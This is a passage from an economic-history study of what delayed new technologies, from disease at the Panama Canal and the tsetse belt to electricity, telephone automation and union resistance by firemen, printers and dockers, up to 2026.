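### How much disease delayed the canal

The Panama Canal opened in August 1914, 25 years later than the technical commission's estimate implied. Little digging took place for 15 of those years, from 1889 to 1904. A successor company started in 1894 with only about $12 million and never employed more than about 4,000 people. French investors had lost faith after a bribery scandal, and the United States spent years considering a route through Nicaragua and then negotiating with Colombia, which owned Panama until 1903.

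To estimate the effect of disease, suppose that nobody in Panama had caught yellow fever or malaria. The sea-level plan would still have failed because of landslides. If the French company had still switched to locks in 1888, but had kept its investors, it might have needed about ten more years. The Americans took ten, with better machinery and some of the digging already done by the French. The canal would then have opened around 1898 instead of 1914, so disease would account for 16 years of the delay.

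If the investors would have lost faith even without disease, work would still have stopped in 1889 and resumed in 1904. Disease would then account only for the time the Americans lost to it, probably a year or two.

The true delay is probably between these estimates, perhaps five to ten years. The cost overruns and slides were bad enough to frighten investors even without fever, so 16 years looks too high. But sickness used up money and experienced engineers when the company was short of both, so one or two years is probably too low. Even 16 years is less than the 20 that would count as durable if resistance had caused the delay.

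### The tsetse fly and draught animals

The tsetse fly, which lives only in Africa, carries parasites that cause sleeping sickness in people and nagana, a usually fatal disease, in cattle and horses. Wild animals carry the same parasites without falling ill, so the disease does not die out when it kills livestock. Without draught animals, farmers could not easily use ploughs, and traders had little use for carts.

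Alsan (2015), in *The Effect of the TseTse Fly on African Development*, set out to measure how much difference this made. No reliable map shows where the fly lived before colonial rule, so she calculated where it could have lived. Laboratory experiments had established how temperature and humidity affect the fly's birth rate *B* and death rate *M*. With an allowance for the extra deaths that crowding causes, the population settles at

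$$N^*=\left(\frac{B-M}{\varphi}\right)^{1/\psi}$$

where *φ* and *ψ* describe the effect of crowding. Alsan calculated *N*\* from climate records for 1871 and rescaled it into a suitability index. She then compared the index with anthropologists' descriptions of nearly 500 African ethnic groups.

A one-standard-deviation rise in the index lowered the share of groups with large domesticated animals by 23 percentage points, from an average of 63%. It also lowered the share practicing intensive farming by 9 points and the share using plows by 6, and was associated with about half the population density.

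To test whether a hot, humid climate alone could have caused all this, Alsan calculated the same index for the tropics outside Africa, where the climate would suit the fly but the fly is absent. There the index had almost no connection with keeping animals. She also shifted the birth-rate curve slightly, so that it described an imaginary insect with different needs, and the effects in Africa disappeared. Both results strongly suggest that the fly itself kept livestock out.

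The evidence on ploughs is weaker. When Alsan looked only at tropical Africa, in the sample she used for the comparison with other continents, plough use had no connection with the index. She also estimated what tropical Africa would have looked like with the index one standard deviation lower:

| Share of ethnic groups with | Tropical Africa | With less tsetse | Eurasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large domesticated animals | 60% | 84% | 83% |
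| Intensive farming | 28% | 36% | 72% |
| Ploughs | 3% | 11% | 72% |
| Centralized government | 30% | 43% | 63% |

With less tsetse, Africans would have kept animals about as often as Eurasians did, but the gap in plough use would have narrowed by only about an eighth. Even that estimate is doubtful, because it comes largely from an unexplained pattern in India, China and Indonesia, where groups in places with a high tsetse index used ploughs more. Something else must have kept most African farmers from using ploughs. Alsan did not measure wheeled transport, so the fly's effect on carts is a reasonable guess.

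The army doctor David Bruce showed in the 1890s that tsetse flies carry nagana, but no large campaign has eradicated the flies. Unlike the canal builders, Africans avoided the disease by using a substitute. After many centuries, locomotives and lorries changed African transport because they did not need animals.

### Quinine and steamers on the Niger

Malaria delayed the use of steamboats in the West African interior for about two decades. In 1832 the Scottish shipbuilder Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger, and only 9 of the 48 Europeans on board survived. A government expedition in 1841 lost more than 40 of about 150. In 1854 William Baikie, a naval surgeon, took the steamer *Pleiad* up the river, made his crew take quinine every day, and brought all the Europeans back alive.

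French chemists had isolated quinine in 1820, so the drug was available throughout this period, but travellers had not routinely taken enough of it before they fell ill. Twenty-two years is an upper limit on the delay caused by disease, because steamer owners also needed a profitable trade and could have relied more on African crews, who were less vulnerable to malaria.

Once Europeans could survive on the river, their steamers met opposition from traders in the Niger delta. These traders had made their living buying goods inland and selling them to Europeans on the coast, and the steamers cut them out. In 1859 people in the delta attacked one of Laird's steamers and killed two men. The Royal Navy later sent warships to protect the trade.

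### Cholera and machines in France

An epidemic can also affect technology by making workers scarce. Scarcity should encourage employers to buy machines that replace workers and discourage them from buying machines that need workers to run them. Franck (2024), in *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation*, tested this with the French cholera epidemics of 1832, 1849 and 1854, which together killed about 350,000 people. He used summer temperature as an instrumental variable, since cholera spread more in the cooler and damper north.

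He found both effects. In farming, departments with more cholera deaths acquired more mechanized ploughs per labourer. In mining, they had fewer steam engines per worker the following year, but the difference then disappeared. The reduction lasted longer in textiles, where a district with the median death toll had 1.84% less steam horsepower six to ten years after the 1854 epidemic. If steam power was growing by 5% a year, that is a delay of about four months.

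The result for farming fits the English experience after 1830, when cheap labour discouraged farmers from replacing their threshing machines. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. The median department lost 0.057% of its people, and by Franck's main estimate this raised the number of ploughs per labourer by 7.5% of the average. An ordinary regression gives an effect less than a sixth as large. Cool summers may have affected farming in ways other than through the epidemics, although Franck points out that these summers were not unusual. He found no lasting effect on industry, and suggests that the epidemics encouraged people to learn to read, which gave factories more of the workers they needed.

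### Death rates in industrial towns

Ordinary urban disease killed far more people than cholera did. In the early 1840s, life expectancy at birth was about 25 years in Manchester and Liverpool, compared with about 41 in England and Wales. Factory towns needed constant migration from the countryside to grow, and employers probably had to pay more to attract workers.

Disease slowed industrial technology at most slightly. Manchester's population roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and where disease raised wages, it may have given mill owners another reason to buy machines. Nobody has estimated the delay in years. Towns reduced their death rates over several decades, mainly with sewers and clean water, though ratepayers who did not want to pay often delayed the work.

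### Why opposition is harder to remove

Yellow fever had troubled Panama for centuries, but it disappeared within six years of Reed's experiments. The method that worked in Havana also worked in Panama, with some changes, because the mosquitoes did not adapt to it. Malaria parasites later evolved resistance to several drugs, but this took many years and involved no intent to obstruct projects such as the canal.

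People who oppose a technology can change their methods as soon as the old ones fail, so the defeat of one tactic is little evidence of how long their opposition will last. After troops put down the Swing riots, farm labourers burned the property of farmers who repaired their threshing machines. Augsburg's braid-makers got the ban on ribbon looms renewed 34 years after the emperor first imposed it.

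Unlike diseases, opponents can also accept compensation or change their minds. The Marquess of Stafford dropped his opposition after accepting railway shares, and the Qing court came to support railways after losing a war. A disease may last for centuries if nobody finds a remedy or a substitute, as in the tsetse belt, but opposition lasts only while opponents have a reason to resist and enough power to do it.

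## Electricity and the telephone, 1880–1980

Firms were slow to adopt electricity and the automatic telephone exchange because their buildings, equipment and working routines suited older methods. American factories took about four decades to gain much from electric motors. The country's dominant telephone company closed its last manual exchange 89 years after the automatic switch was invented, although it had wanted to automate for the last 60 of those years. Both technologies also had opponents. British towns obstructed private electricity companies in the 1880s, and Thomas Edison tried to turn Americans against a rival electrical system. Neither effort clearly caused more than a few years' delay.

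### The British Electric Lighting Acts

A company that wanted to light a district from one generating station usually had to lay cables under the streets. The Electric Lighting Act of August 1882 let it apply for permission to the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce. After 21 years the local authority could buy the company's system by paying only the second-hand value of the equipment and nothing for the profits of the business.

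Parliament wanted to avoid private monopolies like those of the gas companies. In 1879 a select committee advised that any electrical monopoly should last only long enough to repay the investors, according to a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (*HL Deb 03 August 1882 vol 273 cc567-77*). But many towns owned gasworks whose income was threatened by electric light, and they argued their case before the committee that considered the bill. Local authorities could then obstruct a company by refusing its application, demanding a large deposit, or getting permission to supply electricity themselves and leaving it unused.

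By February 1888 the Board of Trade had issued 64 permissions to companies and 17 to local authorities. Its president told the Commons that he knew of none in use, as Hansard's *HC Deb 23 February 1888 vol 322 c1226* records. That August, Parliament extended the 21 years to 42, and many new supply companies promptly sold shares to the public.

The timing suggests that the Act delayed public electricity supply by up to six years, and many historians have blamed it. Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, put more of the blame on a stock-market crash. In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million from British investors, while Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886. About half of the British money went to the Anglo-American Brush company and the local firms that had bought rights to its lighting system. In August 1882 the Brush directors paid out the local firms' money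 as a special dividend. In December they demanded more cash from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The shares collapsed, and for years investors avoided companies that made electrical equipment.

Some suppliers also found a way around the Act. A Liverpool company started in 1883 without the town's approval by stringing its cables over roofs. The town bought it in 1896 at a price that gave shareholders a return of 9.3% a year. Kennedy and Delargy calculate an average return of 11.1% for 14 private companies that local authorities took over, and they found only one compulsory purchase before 1914. The fear of a cheap forced sale was therefore mistaken, but investors in 1883 could not know that, so it could still deter them. Many of the companies that sold shares after the law changed had been waiting for the change.

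The six years can't be divided neatly between the law and the crash. If investors would have avoided electricity after the crash anyway, a better law in 1883 would have achieved little. Much of the law's effect also counts as friction rather than resistance, since Parliament was trying to control monopolies, not to keep out electric light. Only the obstruction by towns protecting their gasworks clearly counts as resistance, and nobody has measured its effect separately.

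### Britain, the United States and Germany

Edison opened a demonstration power station in London in March 1882, six months before his first station in New York. He then concentrated on making the New York station reliable and profitable. In Berlin, Emil Rathenau did the same with a company that used Edison's system. American and German manufacturers also looked for customers who would use electricity during the day, such as tramways, so that the same generators could earn money for more hours. Britain had few manufacturers strong enough to do this. William Siemens, who had just built an electric railway in Ireland, died in 1883, and his brother moved the family's work on electric power to Berlin.

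Kennedy and Delargy think local control did more harm than the 21-year rule. Each town had its own supply, so Britain gave up the savings from large stations serving whole regions. Newcastle was an exception, because its industrialists, town leaders and electrical engineers had family ties and shared an interest in cheap power. Parliament did not set up a board to build a national grid until 1926.

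British factories nevertheless used electric power about as widely as American ones by the end of the 1930s, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). Electricity supplied nearly 80% of the power in American factories by 1929, so Britain reached that level at most about ten years later. Even if local control caused the whole delay, it would be well short of the 20 years that count as durable.

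### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Edison's company sold direct current, which flows in one direction. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its advantage was that a transformer could easily change its voltage. A wire with resistance *R* that carries a current *I* loses power *I*²*R* as heat. To deliver power *P* at voltage *V*, a station needs a current of *P*/*V*, so the loss is

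$$\text{loss}=\frac{P^2R}{V^2}$$

A wire delivering the same power at ten times the voltage loses a hundredth as much energy. Westinghouse's higher-voltage stations could therefore serve distant customers through thin wires, while Edison's had to be close to theirs.

By 1888 Edison was losing business to Westinghouse, and his company began to present alternating current as a public danger. The fear had some basis, since high-voltage lines killed at least five people in New York in the last four months of 1889. According to the Edison Papers, the company called the Westinghouse system the "executioner's current" and supported more municipal control of electricity suppliers. Edison had calves and a horse electrocuted in front of a state committee that was choosing a method of execution. Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry* says that Edison secretly paid the designer of New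 York's electric chair to use alternating current.

The campaign against alternating current failed within about four years. Alternating current kept gaining customers, and in 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston, which already made alternating-current equipment, to form General Electric. Edison's investors could then sell alternating current themselves, so they had no reason to oppose it. The outcome fits Mokyr's point about owners shut out by a patent, since Westinghouse had bought Nikola Tesla's patents in 1888.

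Direct current lasted much longer than the campaign against alternating current. Some Manhattan buildings had lifts that ran on direct current, and the local utility supplied it until 2007.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

Electric motors met little organized opposition in American factories, but they took decades to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), all the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

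A manufacturer probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. They could then switch off idle groups, which typically saved 20–25% of their coal. But fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

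The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less handling. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and use travelling cranes. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same workers, machinery and floor space.

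The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 that most owners still waited because they had already paid for working steam plants, so electricity had to save enough to cover the full cost of new equipment and often a new building. An owner building a new factory had to buy a power system anyway. Electrification therefore depended partly on how quickly old factories wore out and were replaced.

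| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years before it rose in the 1920s. David and Wright found that it rose most in the industries that electrified most. They also attribute the timing to much cheaper electricity from large power stations after about 1914 and to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped push industrial wages 50–70% higher relative to prices and so encouraged firms to reorganize.

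Many Japanese workshops had never used steam. Small weaving firms went straight from hand looms to power looms with electric motors, and by 1930 Japanese industry had electrified more completely than American industry. This supports David's explanation, since these firms had no steam plant to write off. But Japan also started later and could copy methods worked out elsewhere, so old equipment may not explain the whole difference.

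### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

The spread of electricity in Sweden led to more strikes, but the strikers were not trying to stop electrification. Fewer than 5% of Swedish parishes were connected to an electricity grid in 1906, and more than 40% were by 1916. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) compared this expansion with records of strikes in 2,470 parishes.

Places with growing industries might have attracted both power lines and strikes. To avoid this problem, Molinder and colleagues used the route of a state-built power line between two large hydroelectric plants. The state had chosen the plants' sites mainly for their waterfalls, so the parishes in between got electricity early because of their location.

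Strikes became more common in these parishes after electrification. Most were for gains such as higher pay or shorter hours, not against job losses or wage cuts, and they were most frequent in industries that were hiring. Electricity had given these workers more bargaining power. Employers who had invested in electrical machinery also had more to lose from a stoppage.

The English threshing machine had the opposite effect, causing the most unrest where labourers had few other jobs. But the Swedish evidence doesn't rule out harm from electricity. Electric motors replaced many unskilled farm workers, who were hard to organize and had no lasting national union until 1918. Workers whose jobs are disappearing are also unlikely to win a strike, so they may not start one.

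### The replacement of telephone operators

Early telephone users asked an operator to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that could make these connections automatically. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. About 32% of its network used dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

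AT&T had good reasons to automate sooner. With *Q* subscribers, a network has

$$\frac{Q(Q-1)}{2}$$

possible connections, which is more than a billion for a city with 45,000 subscribers. The work of connecting calls therefore grew much faster than the number of customers. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, operators made up over half of its workforce, and it worried about running out of suitable young women to hire. It also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

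*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) gives two explanations for the delay. The first is that the operator's work was connected to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators timed calls for billing, gave out information, handled emergencies and helped callers who had trouble. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings. It also had to change its numbers, because callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the dial so that callers could dial the first letters of the name.

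The second explanation is that automation saved far more in cities. If each possible connection costs *c* to serve by hand and *c*′ by machine, the saving is roughly

$$(c-c')\frac{Q^2}{2}$$

A city with ten times as many subscribers therefore saves about a hundred times as much. Adoption followed this pattern closely. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of those ranked below 500.

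This theory doesn't fit the earliest adopters well. Small independent companies were using Strowger's switches in the 1890s, often in rural exchanges that could not afford a night operator. Independents had also installed them in Chicago and Dayton by 1904, when AT&T's engineers went to study the switches there. In its own early trials, AT&T found no real savings or improvement in service. A company with more competition might have tried harder to make the switches work, but Feigenbaum and Gross think competition could also have slowed automation by leaving each company with fewer customers to share the cost.

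When a smaller city changed to dial service, the number of telephone operators there fell by nearly half. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later, although younger women found other jobs. Newspapers reported the losses, and operators' union representatives confronted AT&T executives at congressional hearings. But the hearings came around 1940, when most of the network was already automatic, and many of the remaining manual exchanges were in places too small for automation to save much.

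Automation was just as slow in other countries. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia the change lasted from 1912 to 1991. Both countries had state-owned telephone services, so AT&T's private monopoly can't be the main reason automation took so long.

### Mistaking friction for resistance

The order in which cities automated their telephone exchanges suggests that costs, rather than union resistance, caused most of the delay. The automatic switch threatened nearly 200,000 jobs, a union objected, and the last manual exchange closed 89 years after the switch was invented. If the union had caused most of the delay, adoption should have been slowest where operators were best organized, whatever the size of the city.

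Friction this large also casts doubt on estimates of how long resistance delayed earlier technologies. Telephone switching took longer to automate, without any ban, than Prussia took to permit the ribbon loom, so a long gap between a ban and open use is weak evidence by itself that resistance caused the delay. The Prussian case is stronger because the loom did not require reorganizing a whole industry, and it spread quickly around Basel, where merchants were free to use it. Without a comparison like Basel, even a delay of several decades may owe little to a technology's opponents.

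## Trade unions and automation, 1940–2026

Telephone operators had little influence over how fast AT&T automated, but some other workers could delay new machines for years. Locomotive firemen, musicians, printers and dockers had strong unions and, by the 1940s, a legal right to strike. American firemen kept jobs on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend, until the 1980s. New York printers kept computers from taking over typesetting at the city's main newspapers for about ten years. East Coast dockers have won a ban on fully automated terminals that runs until 2030. Most of these disputes ended, or paused, when the union accepted some machines in return for job guarantees or money.

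### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire and watched the boiler. Diesels required neither task, and some American railways ran diesel yard engines without firemen in the 1920s. In October 1936 the firemen's union demanded a fireman on every type of locomotive, and in February 1937 the railways agreed, with a few exceptions such as light yard engines. They had little reason to refuse, because they owned few diesels. Emergency Board No. 208, which Ronald Reagan appointed to help settle the dispute over firemen, wrote in its *Report to the President* (1985) that the railways had 218 diesel locomotives and 43,624 steam ones at the time of the agreement. Six of the nine railways on their negotiating committee owned no diesels.

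By 1959 diesels had replaced steam, and the concession had become expensive. In 1962 a presidential commission advised the railways to stop hiring firemen for freight and yard work. The commission drew on a Canadian inquiry, after which the union had let Canadian railways run trains without firemen. The American firemen rejected the recommendation. In 1963 Congress ordered compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. Emergency Board No. 177, which examined the same dispute in 1970, said Congress had never done this before.

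The arbitrators let the union choose 10% of freight and yard jobs that would keep a fireman. Firemen with more than ten years' service kept their rights, while the newest received severance pay and left. The dispute covered some 30,000 jobs, and the railways shed about 18,000 firemen in two years. After the award expired, the courts ruled that the railways could not use it to cut more jobs. A 1972 agreement kept firemen on mainly as trainee engineers. In 1985 Reagan's panel recommended ending the remaining jobs by not replacing the men who left. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past" put the number of remaining jobs at about 5,000.

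The union did not delay the adoption of diesel locomotives. American railways switched to them almost completely in about twenty years, because diesels saved enough on fuel and repairs to be worth buying even with an unnecessary crew member in the cab.

### The musicians' recording ban

On 1 August 1942 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, banned the union's members from making records. Radio stations and venues with jukeboxes were playing records where they might have hired a band. In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban if record companies paid a royalty to support unemployed musicians, but the companies refused. *The Silence Was Deafening*, an account from the union's New York branch, Local 802, describes the proposal as new because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by technology.

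The University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* describes how record companies prepared for the ban by stockpiling recordings and searching their back catalogues for possible hits. The companies also recorded singers without instruments. DownBeat (2024) recounts how Decca planned a Bing Crosby session with no musicians.

Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and agreed to pay the union's fund between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. By then, according to WorldHistory.us, the government was lifting wartime limits on shellac, which was used to make records, and the two companies feared that Decca would flood the market.

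Petrillo wanted a payment more than he wanted to get rid of records, much as many machine-breakers had wrecked machines to bargain. The ban kept most instrumental music out of Decca's studios for just over a year and out of the largest companies' studios for 27 months, but radio stations kept playing the records they had. Studio musicians gave up the most. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls him their enemy because they lost millions of dollars in wages and the royalties on their recordings went to the fund.

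### Newspaper typesetting in New York and London

Newspaper printers typed stories on a Linotype, which cast each line in hot metal. From the early 1960s, computers could do part of this work by deciding where lines should break, and photographic typesetting later eliminated the metal. Bertram Powers, president of the New York printers' union, Typographical Union No. 6, led a 114-day newspaper strike over automation and pay in 1962–63. The New York Times first tried to introduce computer typesetting in 1964. In 1965, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, the city's publishers bargained away their right to new forms of automation.

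Powers would sell that right, but at a high price. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, he asked for half the wage savings. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, thought the struggling paper could not afford this and gave up the computer, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

The printers' position weakened as the machines improved. In May 1974 they struck the Daily News and found that the paper could print two million copies a day without them. That July they accepted an eleven-year contract that let the Times and the Daily News automate fully. The vote was 1,009 to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. In return, the publishers in effect guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* dates the last Linotype issue of the Times to 2 July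 1978.

The Times took four years to change over even with the union's agreement. If the union had agreed in 1964, the paper could hardly have finished before 1968, so the union delayed the changeover by at most about ten years. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the equipment available in 1964 could do much less.

London's printers tried to stop journalists from typing stories directly into a computer, which would have made the printers' retyping unnecessary. The owner of The Times and The Sunday Times shut both papers for almost a year from December 1978 to force the unions to accept new technology, then reopened them without winning direct typing. Journalists at the Nottingham Evening Post already typed their stories directly. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch, who had bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, moved four national titles to a plant he had secretly equipped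 at Wapping. He dismissed about 5,500 print workers who had gone on strike. They gave up after a year without getting their jobs back.

Printers in New York and London resisted automation for about the same length of time, but those in New York won lifetime jobs while those in London were fired. Bertram Powers, who led the New York printers' union, settled within months of learning that the Daily News could publish during a strike. The London unions also faced new laws against picketing companies that were not part of a dispute, and a court seized one union's assets under those laws.

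### What West Coast employers paid the dockers

Before container shipping began in 1956, gangs of dockers moved most general cargo piece by piece, under rules that preserved work. On the American West Coast, these rules limited sling loads to 2,100 pounds and often required dockers to unpack pallets on the quay and repack them. In 1957 the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, under Harry Bridges, decided to let employers buy out the rules. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) suggests that the union's leaders thought change was coming anyway, since lorries and trains were taking coastal cargo, and feared that the government would otherwise impose a worse settlement.

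The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. The minimum number of men in a ship's hold fell from eight to four. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for pensions and other benefits, and it guaranteed registered dockers a minimum number of paid hours if machines, rather than a slump in trade, reduced their work. Employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a forbidden strike.

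Keesling's productivity figures make it possible to estimate what the employers gained. If dockers worked *H* hours in a year, at a labour cost of *w* per hour, and handled *I*% as many tons per hour as in 1960, the saving on that year's cargo was

$$S=wH\left(\frac{I}{100}-1\right)$$

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour (1960 = 100) | Labour cost per hour | Saving (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
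| 1961 | 22.3 | 100.6 | $4.42 | $1 |
| 1962 | 21.2 | 111.6 | $4.65 | $11 |
| 1963 | 22.5 | 115.2 | $4.89 | $17 |
| 1964 | 22.5 | 124.4 | $5.08 | $28 |
| 1965 | 24.4 | 130.8 | $5.31 | $40 |
| 1966, first half | 13.3 | 140.0 | $5.89 | $31 |

The savings total about $128 million, so employers paid the fund about 23 cents for every dollar they saved. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the savings at about $200 million. Neither figure subtracts the cost of new machines, and a change in the mix of cargo could account for some of the gain. Even so, employers almost certainly saved much more than they paid.

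In 1966 the two sides renewed the deal for $34.5 million over five years and designed it for older men. A docker aged 62 with 25 years' service could retire with $13,000, but the payment fell by $83.33 for every month he kept working after qualifying, up to a total of $3,000. The new contract dropped the wage guarantee, and in 1971 the dockers began a strike that lasted 134 days. They won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week and a levy of a dollar a ton on some containers. By 1977 they handled almost three times as much cargo as in 1960, in half the hours.

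In Mokyr's account, practical problems usually keep winners from compensating losers, but the West Coast docks had none of these problems. The union had a register of its members, the harm could be measured in lost hours, and a single employers' association collected the money. But the money went only to dockers already on the register. People who might have become dockers later got nothing and had no vote on the agreement.

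### East Coast guarantees and limits on automation

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association fought much harder. Stowe points out in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* that every contract renewal in the decade before 1966 led to a strike and a court order suspending the strike. The union eventually accepted smaller gangs in exchange for a guaranteed annual income. The economic historian Marc Levinson notes that a tax on containers was still paying for New York dockers' guaranteed incomes in 2005.

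This resistance did not keep containers out of New York, where container shipping began. Levinson (2006), in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975*, finds that containers devastated the city's economy, partly because factories no longer needed to be near the port. Capital & Main reports that the number of dockers in New York and New Jersey has fallen from 35,000 in the 1950s to about 3,500.

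The union's current fight is over driverless machines that move containers. Its members struck from 1 to 3 October 2024 and ratified a new six-year contract in February 2025. The *Master Contract*, published by the employers' alliance USMX, bars ports from Maine to Texas from using fully automated terminals or equipment, or operating ship-to-shore cranes remotely, before October 2030. The previous contract also banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023). The employers also agreed to raise the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour.

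The contract does allow partial automation, but the employer and the local union first have 120 days to negotiate. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If that fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the hearing. The union can therefore delay a permitted machine by about seven months plus the length of the hearing. It can also insist on one operator for each large yard crane while a terminal is serving both ships and lorries. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* adds that employers may not use automation or AI for clerical work.

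These limits were still in force in late 2026. Elsewhere, the dispute was spreading from cranes to software. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* covers one such campaign.

### Rotterdam, Shanghai and Long Beach

Rotterdam opened a terminal with driverless vehicles and automated stacking cranes in 1993, and Shanghai opened a much larger one in 2017. The East Coast ban is due to expire in 2030, 37 years after the Rotterdam opening. That gap does not measure how long the union has delayed automation, because most of the world's container terminals are not automated, including many with weak unions, and Rotterdam's dockers are well organized.

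Differences in productivity are just as hard to attribute to the union. Shanghai's automated terminal was new, so its designers did not have to fit machines around an old yard, and very large ships unload more containers there per visit. Los Angeles and Long Beach both had automated terminals but came near the bottom of the World Bank's ranking for 2021, because a surge of imports had overwhelmed them. The International Transport Forum concluded that year that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automation may still save terminal owners money on wages, so it can be worthwhile even if the cranes move no faster.

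The West Coast is a better comparison, because its ports share a national economy and legal system with those in the east. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cites contracts that allow employers there to automate, a right they won in 2008 in exchange for giving the union more maintenance work. Long Beach opened a terminal in 2016 where, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, driverless trucks and cranes replace human operators. The eastern ban could therefore explain a 14-year delay by 2030. But only about a quarter of the terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated by 2024, so the ban has probably made no difference at most eastern terminals.

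USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal where modern yard cranes nearly doubled volume, which gave dockers more hours. The union, however, blames automation for the loss of 600 jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Both could be right, since a terminal that uses fewer workers per container can still add hours by taking trade from its neighbours.

### Why some unions held out longer

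The dates give an upper limit for the delay in each case:

| Use of the technology | First possible or attempted | Accepted or imposed | Longest delay the union could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesels without firemen, United States | 1937 | 1966 for about 18,000 jobs, 1985 for the last | 29 years, 48 years |
| New commercial recordings, United States | 1942 | 1944 | 27 months |
| Computer typesetting, New York | 1964 | 1974 | 10 years |
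| Direct typing by journalists, London | 1978 | 1986 | 8 years |
| Containers, West Coast | 1956 | 1960 | 4 years |
| Fully automated terminals, East Coast | 2016 | 2030 at the earliest | 14 years |

Only the firemen clearly caused a durable delay. The railways made no concerted effort to remove them until 1956, but even counting from then, the last jobs survived for 29 years. Some of those firemen were useful as trainees after 1972, so not all of the later cost was wasted.

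The law favoured the firemen for most of that time. The Railway Labor Act kept existing rules in force during a long series of negotiations and inquiries, so the union could preserve those rules by refusing to agree. Congress suspended this advantage in 1963, and most of the job losses came soon afterwards. Competition also helped end the dispute. In 1985 Reagan's panel argued that the railways could not keep paying unnecessary firemen while lorries took their freight.

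Dockers can hold out because ships have to use a port, and employers can't move New York's harbour to a place with cheaper labour. Even a small group may have enough leverage. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, some 2% of the ports' workers, were negotiating a new contract. Employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the cargo (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026), and more than 110 trade associations called for a settlement (Schuler, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal*, 2026). Automation was not the issue, but dockers who want to block a machine have the same leverage. The East Coast contract also covers every major port from Maine to Texas, so an employer there can't lose business to a neighbouring port that automates fully.

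Musicians did not control a bottleneck, because record companies could sell old recordings during their recording ban. Competition between the companies helped the musicians, because Decca's settlement put pressure on RCA Victor and Columbia to settle too. Printers controlled a bottleneck only until newspapers could be produced without them.

### Computing outside the composing room

While New York's printers held off computer typesetting, computing advanced quickly. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and in 1971 Intel began selling a microprocessor, a central processor on one chip. Banks, airlines, laboratories and the armed forces paid for most of this progress. Newspapers were minor customers, and many outside New York bought typesetting computers anyway. When the Times changed over in 1978, it could buy far better equipment than what the union had refused in 1964.

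The dockers' ban on AI in clerical work has even less reach. It applies to one occupation on two coasts of one country, and AI companies have more than a billion users elsewhere.

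## Nuclear power, 1954–2026

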